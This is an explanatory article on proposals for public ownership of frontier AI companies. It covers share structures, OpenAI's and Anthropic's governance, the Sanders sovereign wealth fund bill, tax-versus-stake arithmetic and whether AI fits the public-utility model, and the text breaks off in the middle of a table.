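# Public Ownership of Advanced AI: Utilities, Public Funds and Who Would Control Them

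## What does it mean for the public to own advanced AI?

Public ownership of advanced AI is the idea that citizens should own part or all of the companies that build the most capable general AI models, whether through the state, a common fund or accounts in their own names. These businesses are usually called frontier AI companies, and the American ones discussed most in this debate are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their current owners are founders, employees, investors and, in OpenAI's case, a charity.

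Public ownership in the political sense gives people a stake because they are citizens, whether or not they have money to invest. A "public company", by contrast, is one whose shares anybody can buy on a stock exchange. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a public company, and most people with a pension or an index fund probably own a small part of it, but people without savings own none.

There is less agreement about what the stake would consist of. Some supporters mainly want the public to share in the profits, while others want it to have a say in what the companies build and release. A stake can provide either without the other, so people could vote for one and get only the other.

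### Shares, votes and directors

Lantern, an invented company that sells an AI tutor, has 100 shares. Ana, the founder, holds 60, and Ben, an early investor, holds 40. An ordinary share gives its owner two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are the claim on dividends (profits that a company pays out) and on the proceeds of selling the shares. If Lantern pays out $100, Ana gets $60 and Ben gets $40. Control rights are the power to vote, appoint directors and block decisions. Lantern has three directors, who hire and oversee the chief executive. Shareholders usually vote on each director's seat separately, so Ana's 60 votes let her choose all three directors, and Ben can't choose any even though he gets 40 percent of the dividends.

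Ana's directors still cannot do whatever Ana likes. They owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its shareholders. If they sold Lantern's software to Ana's cousin for a dollar, Ben could go to court. If the tutor taught a pupil nonsense, the pupil could not sue the directors for breach of that duty. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains the company's own governance, notes that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, so the main mechanisms of corporate law push directors towards stockholders' financial interests.

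Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, offers a type of corporation called the public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic both take this form. It lets directors consider more than shareholders' returns, but it gives outsiders no way to make them do so, as Anthropic concedes.

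Companies that need money often sell new shares, which shrinks the existing owners' percentages. This is called dilution, and it can make owners lose control of a company even when the new shares sell at a fair price and the owners lose no money. Suppose Lantern is worth $1,000 and sells 25 new shares to Cleo at $10 each, bringing the total to 125. Ben's 40 shares fall from 40 percent of the company to 32. Ana's 60 fall from 60 percent to 48, so she loses her majority. Neither is poorer, because Lantern now has Cleo's $250 in the bank and each old share is still worth $10.

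Founders who dislike that result use dual-class stock, in which two kinds of share carry the same claim on profits but different numbers of votes. If Ana's shares carry ten votes each, Ana has 600 votes out of 665 after Cleo's investment. Shares like these normally drop to one vote each when sold, so if Ana then sold 48 of those 60 shares, Ana would still have a majority, 120 votes out of 233, with less than a tenth of the claim on profits.

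The right to a company's profits can be entirely separate from control over it. If Cleo's 25 shares carry no votes, Cleo collects a fifth of every dividend but has no say in what Lantern builds. A golden share, by contrast, gives its holder a veto over specified decisions, however small its economic stake. The town where Lantern has its office might hold one that pays no dividends but lets the town block a sale to a foreign buyer. The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the steelmaker. *Shared Code*, a set of governance proposals from the Collective Intelligence Project, suggests giving an outside organisation a golden share in an AI company, which it could use as an emergency brake against specific violations of the company's mission.

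However, the town could use its veto only to block decisions, not to make Lantern spend more on safety testing, lower its prices or pay a dividend.

### Five arrangements

Most proposals for a public role in AI fall into five types, which differ in where the money goes and who is in charge.

| Arrangement | What happens to Lantern | Who receives the money | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private utility | Ana, Ben and Cleo keep their shares; Lantern must serve all comers on regulated terms | Private shareholders, within whatever limits the regulator puts on prices or profits | Lantern's directors, inside the regulator's rules |
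| Public option | Nothing directly; the state launches a rival tutor | Lantern's shareholders keep its profits; taxpayers bear the state service's surplus or loss | The government runs its own service and has no say in Lantern |
| Nationalisation | The state acquires all of Lantern or a controlling share | The treasury, in proportion to its stake | Ministers, or directors whom they appoint |
| Public fund | A pooled fund holds some of Lantern's shares for all citizens | The fund, and then citizens or the state budget, depending on its payout rules | Whoever casts the fund's votes, if its shares have any |
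| Individual accounts | Each citizen holds a few Lantern shares, or a piece of one | Each citizen | Each citizen, if the votes pass through; otherwise the manager of the account |

A government could combine several of these approaches. It could regulate Lantern's prices, put a fifth of the company's stock in a public fund and run a rival tutor.

Regulation gives the state some control but no shares, while nationalisation transfers both money and control. It is much harder to tell who would have control from the names of the other ownership schemes. "Public fund" describes who benefits from the shares but not who votes them, which could be a minister, an independent board, a hired manager or nobody. Two funds with identical stakes in Lantern could pay citizens the same dividend while one picked the chief executive and the other had no influence. The same is true of individual accounts, because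 when a citizen's account holds units in an investment fund, the fund's manager generally votes the shares.

### Who owns and controls the frontier companies now

None of the five companies gives its investors power in simple proportion to their money.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In an October 2025 reorganisation, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group's stock when the reorganisation closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

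Those percentages have since changed. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 from Amazon, NVIDIA and the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a value of $730 billion before the new money came in. If the Foundation bought none of the new stock, that round alone reduced its share from 26 percent to about 22.6 percent (26 × 730/840). As with Ben's stake in Lantern, the percentage fell but the value stayed the same, at about $190 billion. SoftBank has since paid its last instalment and holds about 13 percent, according to Sina's report on SoftBank's November results, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Amazon holds about 5 percent, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Sina's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026). Amazon's $50 billion would have bought nearly 6 percent at the February price, so either more dilution followed or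 Amazon paid more for part of its stake. In November, Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported another round. The Foundation's exact percentage in December 2026 is unclear, but it is very probably below 23.

The Foundation's control does not depend on that number. It has special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that scrutinised the restructuring, says the Foundation can also halt the release of a model, and that only the Foundation can appoint directors, though it is not alone in being able to remove them. The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation had eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and seven of them also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to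 oversee. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI said that one more director would leave the company's board within a year, but most of the Foundation's directors would still sit on both.

The Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 of that year-end value. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation received the stock only in late October and has committed $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks, as its chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone*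 (Taylor, 2025). Still, it shows that a large shareholding can put little money in anyone's hands. The Foundation's directors choose who gets the grants, and citizens have no right to the grants and cannot vote for the directors.

Anthropic has gone further than any of the others in taking the ordinary share apart. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, it lists five classes of stock:

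- Class A, which the public can buy, has a claim on profits and one vote per share.
- Class N has the same claim on profits and, in general, no vote. Its holders are mostly business partners.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has no claim on profits and elects a majority of the board.
- Class F is a single share for the seven co-founders, with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits.
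- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders, votes on a few limited matters and has no claim on profits.

The Trust is a group of people with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose job is to hold the company to its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee. According to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three.

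Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 did not change this arrangement. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed on 20 November. The company sold all but about 24 million of them, and existing stockholders sold the rest, according to terms Anthropic published two days earlier. The founders' share outvotes all the Class A shares together, so someone who bought every Class A share could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Amazon, with about 14.6 percent of the company, and Google, with about 13.4 percent, hold Class N stock, which has no ordinary vote.

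Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic without votes. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), and both companies supply it with computing power. There is no evidence that either has used these ties to pressure Anthropic. But a public fund with the same non-voting stock would have no such contracts, so Google's ability to manage without votes is a poor argument that the public could too.

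The Trust's strength in a real dispute is uncertain. The original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it would run the company only once enough founders had left.

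The founders of Google and Meta control them through dual-class stock, which gives some shares more votes than others. Alphabet, Google's parent, has shares with ten votes, one vote and none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own enough of the ten-vote shares to hold slightly over half the votes with a far smaller part of the equity. At Meta in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had about three-fifths of the votes with roughly an eighth of the stock. Neither company has a counterpart to OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Trust. Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, in February 2026. Before the merger, he held a large majority of SpaceX's votes with less than half of its equity.

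A public stake in Google's AI would also be a stake in search advertising, and a stake in xAI would include a rocket business. A law that transferred half of each company's existing economic stock to the public would also give the public a great deal of money but much less power. The OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's founders and trustees would still choose Anthropic's, unless the law also rewrote the companies' charters.

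### How the idea reached politics

The US government began buying into companies before it turned to AI developers. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, two months after the U.S. Steel deal. OpenAI completed its reorganisation on 28 October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

Public ownership of AI companies themselves became a national political issue in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (the Sanders bill), which would place half the stock of large US AI companies in a public fund. On 5 June, days after Sanders had made his case, President Donald Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he told reporters. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg,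 2026) compares his remarks with Sanders's. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 June that Trump planned to meet the companies the following week about a "partnership" with the public, but that the legal mechanism was unclear. OpenAI has made its own proposal for a public fund.

By late autumn, the discussion also included donations. On 20 November, the day Anthropic's share sale closed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that one of the company's co-founders would soon make a large donation to Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children. He did not name the donor or give an amount, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026).

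## Why own AI companies instead of taxing and regulating them?

Governments can already tax AI companies to raise money and pass laws to change how they behave, so people who want the public to own part of them need to explain why taxes and laws wouldn't be enough. They usually point to where AI came from, what it may do to wages, or the power it gives the people who control it. The arguments about origins and wages are mostly reasons to give people money, which a tax could raise. Concerns about power are harder to address with a tax, but they apply to governments as well as companies.

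### Common inheritance

Sanders starts from the origins of AI. The findings at the beginning of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Congress would adopt along with the rest of the bill, amount to this argument:

1. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it.
2. AI is a public resource, because its economic value comes from books, songs, code, research and conversations that people have produced over generations.
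3. A small number of people took that work without permission, acknowledgment or compensation.
4. The wealth that AI generates must therefore benefit humanity.

Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* compares this inheritance to oil, which Norway and Alaska have used to build public funds.

Ilya Somin, a law professor who blogs at The Volokh Conspiracy, replies in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that the same reasoning would justify confiscating almost anything, because houses, phones and refrigerators also depend on earlier people's discoveries. Somin's own work on democracy draws on ideas from ancient Greece. If an AI company copied particular works illegally, Somin would let the works' owners sue for damages, since a federal fund that took the company's stock would not help them.

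The political theorist Markus Furendal gives a more careful version of the inheritance argument in *Collective ownership of AI* (2024). He distinguishes artists whose influence on a model is easy to trace from everybody else. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose style image generators often imitated, could in principle sell a licence. Licences work badly for ordinary people's data, because one person's data is worth almost nothing until a company combines it with millions of other people's. Most people who use services to sell their data earn between $5 and $15 a month. Many people also gave their work away before they could have known how it would be used. Programmers began answering each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow in 2008, under terms that made the answers the company's property, and the company later sold AI developers access to them.

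Furendal therefore treats the data as a commons that everybody owned together until companies fenced it off. Thomas Paine made a similar argument about land in the 1790s. He thought that people who turned the common earth into private property owed something to everyone else, and he proposed a grant for every person at age 21.

This answers only part of Somin's objection. AI companies use other people's work more directly than a refrigerator maker does, because they copy the work itself. But Furendal accepts that every generation builds on what earlier ones left, so under the argument the public has some claim on most industries and at best a stronger one on AI.

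Data also differs from land because many people can use it at once. If Ana fences a field, Ben can't graze his sheep there, but if Ana copies a website, Ben can still copy it too. A sceptic might compare AI companies to power stations on a river, which own the electricity they make and leave the water flowing for others. Furendal replies that the early companies had uniquely good data, because they found a web full of human writing, whereas later ones will find a web full of AI output, with fewer journalists adding to it. In 2024 he also worried that models trained on such output would get worse. Companies have since built much better models, so a shortage of useful data looks like less of an obstacle than it did. The harm to journalists may well be real, but it is a reason to pay them rather than to take AI companies into public ownership.

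Even if AI companies owe the public something, it's a much bigger claim that they owe it half their stock. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who developed the proposal that Sanders turned into a bill, argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the models would be worthless without the public's data. That is probably true, but the models would also be worthless without chips or electricity, and the suppliers of all three can't each be entitled to half. Furendal himself concludes that the commons argument shows only that companies owe compensation. A tax-funded basic income or capital grant might be enough.

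### Wages and profits

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expect AI to move income from workers to owners of capital. Suppose a country earns $100, of which $60 goes to workers as wages and $40 to owners as profits. AI raises the total to $120, but wages fall to $50 while profits rise to $70. If the government taxes wages at 20 percent, its revenue from them falls from $12 to $10, just as more people need help. If the public acquired a fifth of the $70 in profits, it would receive $14, more than the $10 that workers lost in wages.

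The weakest premise is that wages will fall. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, cite research finding that AI reduced demand for certain tasks but could also raise productivity and demand for workers. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have backed away from their predictions of mass job losses. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, uses those earlier predictions to argue that if executives are right about the damage to people's livelihoods, they can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair.

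A public stake can work as insurance, so its supporters don't need to know who is right. It pays most if AI companies take a large part of the national income, which is when workers would need the money. If the profits never come, the stake pays little, but fewer people need help. This is a good argument as long as the public didn't pay much for the shares.

But the insurance might cover the wrong companies. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete hard on price, much of the profit from AI could go to their customers, such as a bank that replaces half its clerks. Public shares in Anthropic would give those clerks none of the bank's gains. A tax on all corporate profits would capture some of those gains, and so would a small public stake in every listed company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention a levy to collect such a stake, though for another purpose, and estimate that 2 percent of all stock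 listed on US exchanges would be worth a trillion dollars.

A 20 percent tax on profits would raise the same $14 as the public's one-fifth share. Furendal thinks ownership could still have a political advantage, because many people resent a tax on money they regard as their own, whereas citizens with shares would collect dividends as owners. But the Sanders bill met resentment too, and Somin was calling it expropriation before Sanders had introduced it. Any political advantage may appear only after people have held the shares for some years.

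### Power

A few founders, directors and managers decide what the frontier companies build and release. The eight richest Americans together have over $2.9 trillion, more than the bottom 59 percent of US households combined, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Several of them made their fortunes in older businesses, but if AI becomes as valuable as its developers expect, the people who own it will be even richer.

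Furendal describes two ways this kind of wealth becomes political power. Companies can lobby legislators for looser rules. They can also influence legislators without asking for anything, because legislators who expect a company to move its investment and jobs elsewhere may never propose the tax that voters want.

Taxes and regulations work only while the legislature is strong enough to pass and enforce them. Giving people money doesn't fix this, because a company can pay every citizen a generous dividend and still intimidate their representatives. Public owners could appoint board members, who would take part in decisions before the company acted on them. Furendal finds the power argument the most compelling because taxes could provide compensation or replace lost wages, but might fail against companies powerful enough to undermine the government that collects them.

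He distinguishes this from the political scientist Robert Dahl's broader argument, made in the 1980s, that if people should govern the state democratically, they should govern businesses democratically too. Elections and ordinary laws already give people some say, but they are less useful if companies can overpower elected officials.

The argument has a timing problem, however. A legislature too weak to regulate AI companies would also be too weak to take half their stock. It would have to act while it was still stronger than the companies, and public ownership would then have to last longer than regulation would. It might, since a shareholder can vote every year without needing a new law from Congress. But the companies could lobby a later Congress to sell the shares.

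Even if the timing works, the power might move to the state. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, warned in June that nationalisation would speed up "corporate-government fusion". As Ma reported, Sacks predicted that a government in control of AI could rewrite history, put Americans under mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Somin asks progressives to imagine Trump with the same powers.

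Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, describes a more ordinary route to the same danger. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage. Officials who can threaten a television station over its coverage might also try to influence how a chatbot answers questions about an election. Thierer would rather use broad taxes and general regulations.

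Sacks's prediction is speculative, but Thierer's examples are real, and they show that a government can put pressure on companies in which it owns little or nothing. The commission owns no shares in the broadcasters, and the Pentagon did not need shares in Anthropic to label it a supply-chain risk for refusing to change its product, as Huddleston and DeHaven recount. Keeping the state from owning shares would therefore not stop it from interfering in AI companies. Shares would still make interference easier to hide. A company can challenge a regulation in court, and journalists can read it, but journalists may never hear about an official's phone call to a director the government appointed.

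Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that an independent commission, modelled on the Federal Reserve, would protect the public's shares from political pressure. That would depend on who appoints the commissioners and who can dismiss them. Furendal accepts that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership in a state that voters do not control. The power argument supports spreading control, so it counts against a fund that a president can direct as much as against a company that its founder can direct. One fund with half the votes in every frontier company could leave power more concentrated than it is now, when several rival groups are in charge.

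Security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders share the senator's fear of concentrated power, but they would use separate policies to raise money and to influence AI companies. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* proposes taxes to raise the money and a public option that private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model that does well on transparency and copyright. They admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, so it probably puts little pressure on either company yet.

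### What a stake adds to a tax

The money is easier to compare. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. Suppose Lantern, the invented tutoring company, makes $100 before tax and pays everything left after tax to its shareholders. It owes $21 in tax, so shareholders get $79. A public fund with 5 percent of the shares gets $3.95, and one with 50 percent gets $39.50.

| Public stake | Corporate tax | Dividends to the public | Public total | Left for private shareholders |
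|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21.00 | $0 | $21.00 | $79.00 |
| 5 percent | $21.00 | $3.95 | $24.95 | $75.05 |
| 50 percent | $21.00 | $39.50 | $60.50 | $39.50 |
| 21 percent, with no corporate tax | $0 | $21.00 | $21.00 | $79.00 |

If the tax rate is *t* and the public's stake is *s*, the public receives *t* + *s*(1 − *t*) of every dollar of profit. With a tax rate of 21 percent, adding a 5 percent public stake brings in as much as raising the tax rate to 24.95 percent, and adding a 50 percent stake brings in as much as raising it to 60.5 percent. Private shareholders keep the same amount either way.

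The public would gain a little less than this, because the fund would replace some shareholders who pay tax on their dividends. The richest Americans pay 23.8 percent in federal tax on dividends. If the fund replaced only shareholders like them, its 5 percent stake would add about $3.01 instead of $3.95. Many pension funds and charities pay no such tax, so the true figure is between the two.

The last row of the table is close to a proposal by the economist Dean Baker to have companies give the government stock instead of paying corporate tax. The shares would be non-voting, and the government's percentage stake would roughly equal its target tax rate.

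A stake and a tax stop being equivalent when a company grows without paying anything out. If Lantern's value rises from $1,000 to $5,000 before it has made a profit, the corporate tax brings in nothing, but a 5 percent stake gains $200. Private owners pay no tax on such gains until they sell, and under US law nobody pays income tax on them if the owner keeps the shares until death. By July 2026, the federal stake in Intel was worth five times what the government had paid for it, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). Intel is one success among more than two dozen such deals, so its gain is weak evidence of the average return.

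A share's price is investors' estimate of what it will eventually pay, so this growth isn't a gain on top of future dividends. The fund can wait for the dividends or sell the share for cash now. Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies pay out very little, so a fund that wants to spend money each year has to sell shares and give up votes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think that a fund with half the stock could sell some regularly without losing influence. That seems too optimistic, because if the fund sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to 47.5 percent after one year and just under 30 percent after ten.

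Share buybacks are one way round this problem. Under Baker's design, a company that bought back a tenth of its shares would also buy back a tenth of the government's. If the government held 20 of Lantern's 100 shares, it would sell 2 and keep 18 of the remaining 90, which is still 20 percent. But this only works for companies with spare cash, and companies selling new stock to pay for data centres usually have none.

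It is also harder for companies to avoid sharing profits with a government that owns their stock than to avoid tax. The US corporate rate was 35 percent in 2017, but companies generally paid about 23 percent, as Baker (2017) noted in *Instead of Taxes, Make Corporations Give the Government Stock*. One way to avoid tax is profit shifting, in which a company records its profits in a country with lower taxes. If the government were a shareholder, the company couldn't easily hide profits from it without hiding them from every other shareholder too.

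Still, a small stake recovers little of the lost tax. Suppose Lantern records half its $100 profit in a country with no corporate tax, and no minimum tax applies. Its US tax falls from $21 to $10.50. That leaves $89.50 to pay out, so a 5 percent stake brings in about $4.48 instead of $3.95. The stake recovers only about 53 cents of the $10.50 in lost tax. If a 21 percent stake had replaced the tax, the public would get $21 wherever Lantern recorded the profit.

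Another difference is that the government may have to pay for a stake. Suppose it borrows $50 billion at 4 percent interest to buy 5 percent of a company worth $1 trillion. It would owe $2 billion a year in interest, so the public would gain only if the company paid out more than $40 billion a year or its shares rose. Sanders would make companies issue the stock for free. Somin argues that the Constitution requires compensation. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay for half the company to get the $39.50 in the table.

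The government already shares in companies' losses through the tax system, which weakens the objection that ownership would expose it to losses, as Avi-Yonah (2026) argues in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, citing Baker's work. If Lantern loses $100 one year and makes $100 the next, US law lets it deduct $80 of the loss from the second year's profit and pay $4.20 in tax instead of $21. Avi-Yonah adds that a public fund can hold its shares until the price recovers. But the price might not recover, and that could reduce the annual payments people had come to rely on. The International Center for Law & Economics warns in *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* that ownership would expose taxpayers to the cost of corporate rescues. The Sanders bill bars the fund from bailing out a failing AI company, although Congress could still do so with other money.

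Finally, a tax gives the government no votes in a company. Regulation can make up for some of this, and a law binds every company, even those in which the public owns no shares. But legislators have to define in advance what they want to forbid, while a director can object to the release of a specific model next week. Avi-Yonah considers this regulatory potential the main advantage of public ownership, and he criticises Bearer-Friend and Polcz for settling for limited governance rights. He wants the government to have a golden share in each of the leading AI companies. It could hold these without owning half of the companies' stock, and could collect the money through an ordinary tax.

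## Does frontier AI fit the public-utility model?

A regulated utility keeps its private shareholders, but it must serve everyone who asks and can pay, treat similar customers alike, and charge prices that a regulator approves. Sam Altman has said he sees a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) examines which parts of the industry fit that comparison.

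American law has put such duties on railways, telephone companies and banks, and at times on blacksmiths, wharves and grain elevators. According to Sitaraman, no checklist decided which businesses counted, but they tended to share three features. Other businesses depended on them, they sold a service that customers couldn't trade among themselves, and something kept competition weak. AI models clearly have the first feature, since a bank, a hospital and a tutoring company can all build on the same model. Most customers also use them as a service. It is much less clear whether competition is weak.

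### Natural monopoly

The usual economic reason for regulating a utility is natural monopoly. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than any two or more firms could. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, the condition is that

C(a + b) < C(a) + C(b)

for every way of dividing the output between two firms. If two water companies served the same street, each would have to lay its own pipes, and residents would pay for two sets to get the same water.

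AI has a similar cost structure. Training a model, the long computation that creates it, costs the same whether a thousand people use the result or a billion do. Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models* argued in 2023 that the market served by the leading developers might be a natural monopoly or oligopoly (a market with only a few sellers), and that these developers might then need to be regulated like utilities.

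Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They roughly estimate that a leading company spends $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it for users, and takes in more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one firm could serve everybody for $6 billion. Two firms that split the same customers would spend $7 billion in total, because each would train its own model. The duplication adds about 17 percent to the cost, whereas a second set of water pipes might nearly double the cost of supplying water.

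Strictly speaking, the example still meets the definition, because $6 billion is less than $7 billion. A fixed cost makes one firm cheaper however large the market grows. But Goldstein and Salib's figures show that a monopoly might save too little to be worth the loss of competition. They also point out that models aren't interchangeable. Someone who prefers Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics would be worse off if one firm served everybody with one model.

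The comparison also depends on training costs growing no faster than use. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projected in April 2024 that a leading training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. If training cost $10 billion and running the model still cost $5 billion, splitting the market between two companies would raise the total from $15 billion to $25 billion, because each would have to train its own model. But use has also grown quickly. OpenAI's revenue was running at over $25 billion a year by March 2026, so several companies can probably still afford training runs of that size.

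### Rivals, prices and switching

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. Most of these companies are well behind the leading developers. The OECD also found that the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight over three years. A developer usually keeps such a position for only a few months.

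A secure monopolist would have little reason to cut prices that fast. Still, today's low prices may not last, because the frontier companies have been losing money and investors have been covering the losses. Customers' bills can also rise while prices fall. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and AI agents use many more tokens than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80 percent but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

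Much of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, which developers publish so that anyone with suitable computers can run them. Goldstein and Salib put these models about six months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, outperformed GPT-4 but cost just over $5 million to train, compared with over $100 million for GPT-4. The $5 million excludes the research that made such cheap training possible, but a follower can copy much of that research. If followers keep catching up this quickly, a leader can charge monopoly prices only for the capabilities that are still unique to its newest model.

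Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) doubt that open models will be enough. The companies that run them must still rent computers, often from their competitors, and dominant companies have used open software to strengthen their position before. Google gave away Android, but nearly all smartphones still run either Android or Apple's system. Governments could also weaken competition by restricting open models. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies urged US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly (Miller 2026). A ban might be justified on safety grounds, but it would strengthen the case for utility regulation.

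A more lasting advantage could come from users' data. If more users make a model better, and a better model attracts more users, the leader's advantage grows. Goldstein and Salib think this matters much less than it did, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry about coding agents. A programmer who corrects an agent's work shows the company how an expert solves the problem, and the company may be able to train on that. This seems to be a real advantage for the companies with the most programmers, although the rapid changes in which company leads suggest that it hasn't yet been decisive.

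A person who chats with Claude can easily try Gemini, but a bank that has connected a model to its payment systems, tested it and trained its staff to use it would find switching harder. Businesses that build on large models complain of high switching costs, according to the R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*. That evidence is anecdotal, but the OECD expects the problem to grow as agents become more deeply embedded in companies' systems.

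### Chips and cloud computing

The supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated. According to the OECD, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI in 2023. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the smallest circuits. ASML's machines cost up to $200 million each, Narechania and Sitaraman report.

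These companies look more like monopolies than OpenAI does, but they don't look much like utilities. They sell goods, which a customer can keep for years or resell. A US regulator also has no power to set prices in Taiwan or the Netherlands. Nvidia's market share could fall, because Google designs its own AI chips and other companies are trying to catch up.

Cloud computing, the renting out of computers in large data centres, is a closer match. It is a service that almost every AI developer needs, and switching providers is expensive. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the market. Three large competitors are not a natural monopoly, but they also make or invest in AI models, so they have reasons to favour some customers over others.

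Suppose Lantern, the invented tutoring company, rents its model from a firm that then launches its own tutor. The firm could give its own tutor faster responses or access to each new model a month early. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses this kind of discrimination mathematically and finds that it can be profitable for a firm that controls a needed input, even if the firm doesn't cut its own prices. But the analysis assumes one dominant supplier, and business customers had three major ones in April 2026. Lantern could therefore threaten to switch suppliers, if switching didn't cost too much.

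Utility law has two main remedies. A non-discrimination rule would require the supplier to offer Lantern the same terms as its own tutor. Structural separation goes further and bars a company from competing with its own customers. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal recount that American law once stopped railways from owning the coal they carried, because a railway that owned a mine would overcharge the others. They suggest similar barriers between chip makers, cloud providers and model developers.

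Separation would break up Google, which does all three. It might also remove one of Nvidia's most serious competitors, since Google developed its chips partly to run its own services. A non-discrimination rule makes more sense as a first step because it is less disruptive and easier to reverse. However, a regulator would have to check things that outsiders can't easily see, such as response times.

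### Setting a price

Price regulation is a much larger intervention. A US regulator usually starts with what the company spends and adds a return for its investors:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × capital base)

The capital base is the value of the company's buildings and equipment. Depreciation spreads their cost over the years they last. Suppose an AI company has just bought $100 billion of chips, spends $30 billion a year on electricity, staff and other running costs, and is allowed to earn a 10 percent return.

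| | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
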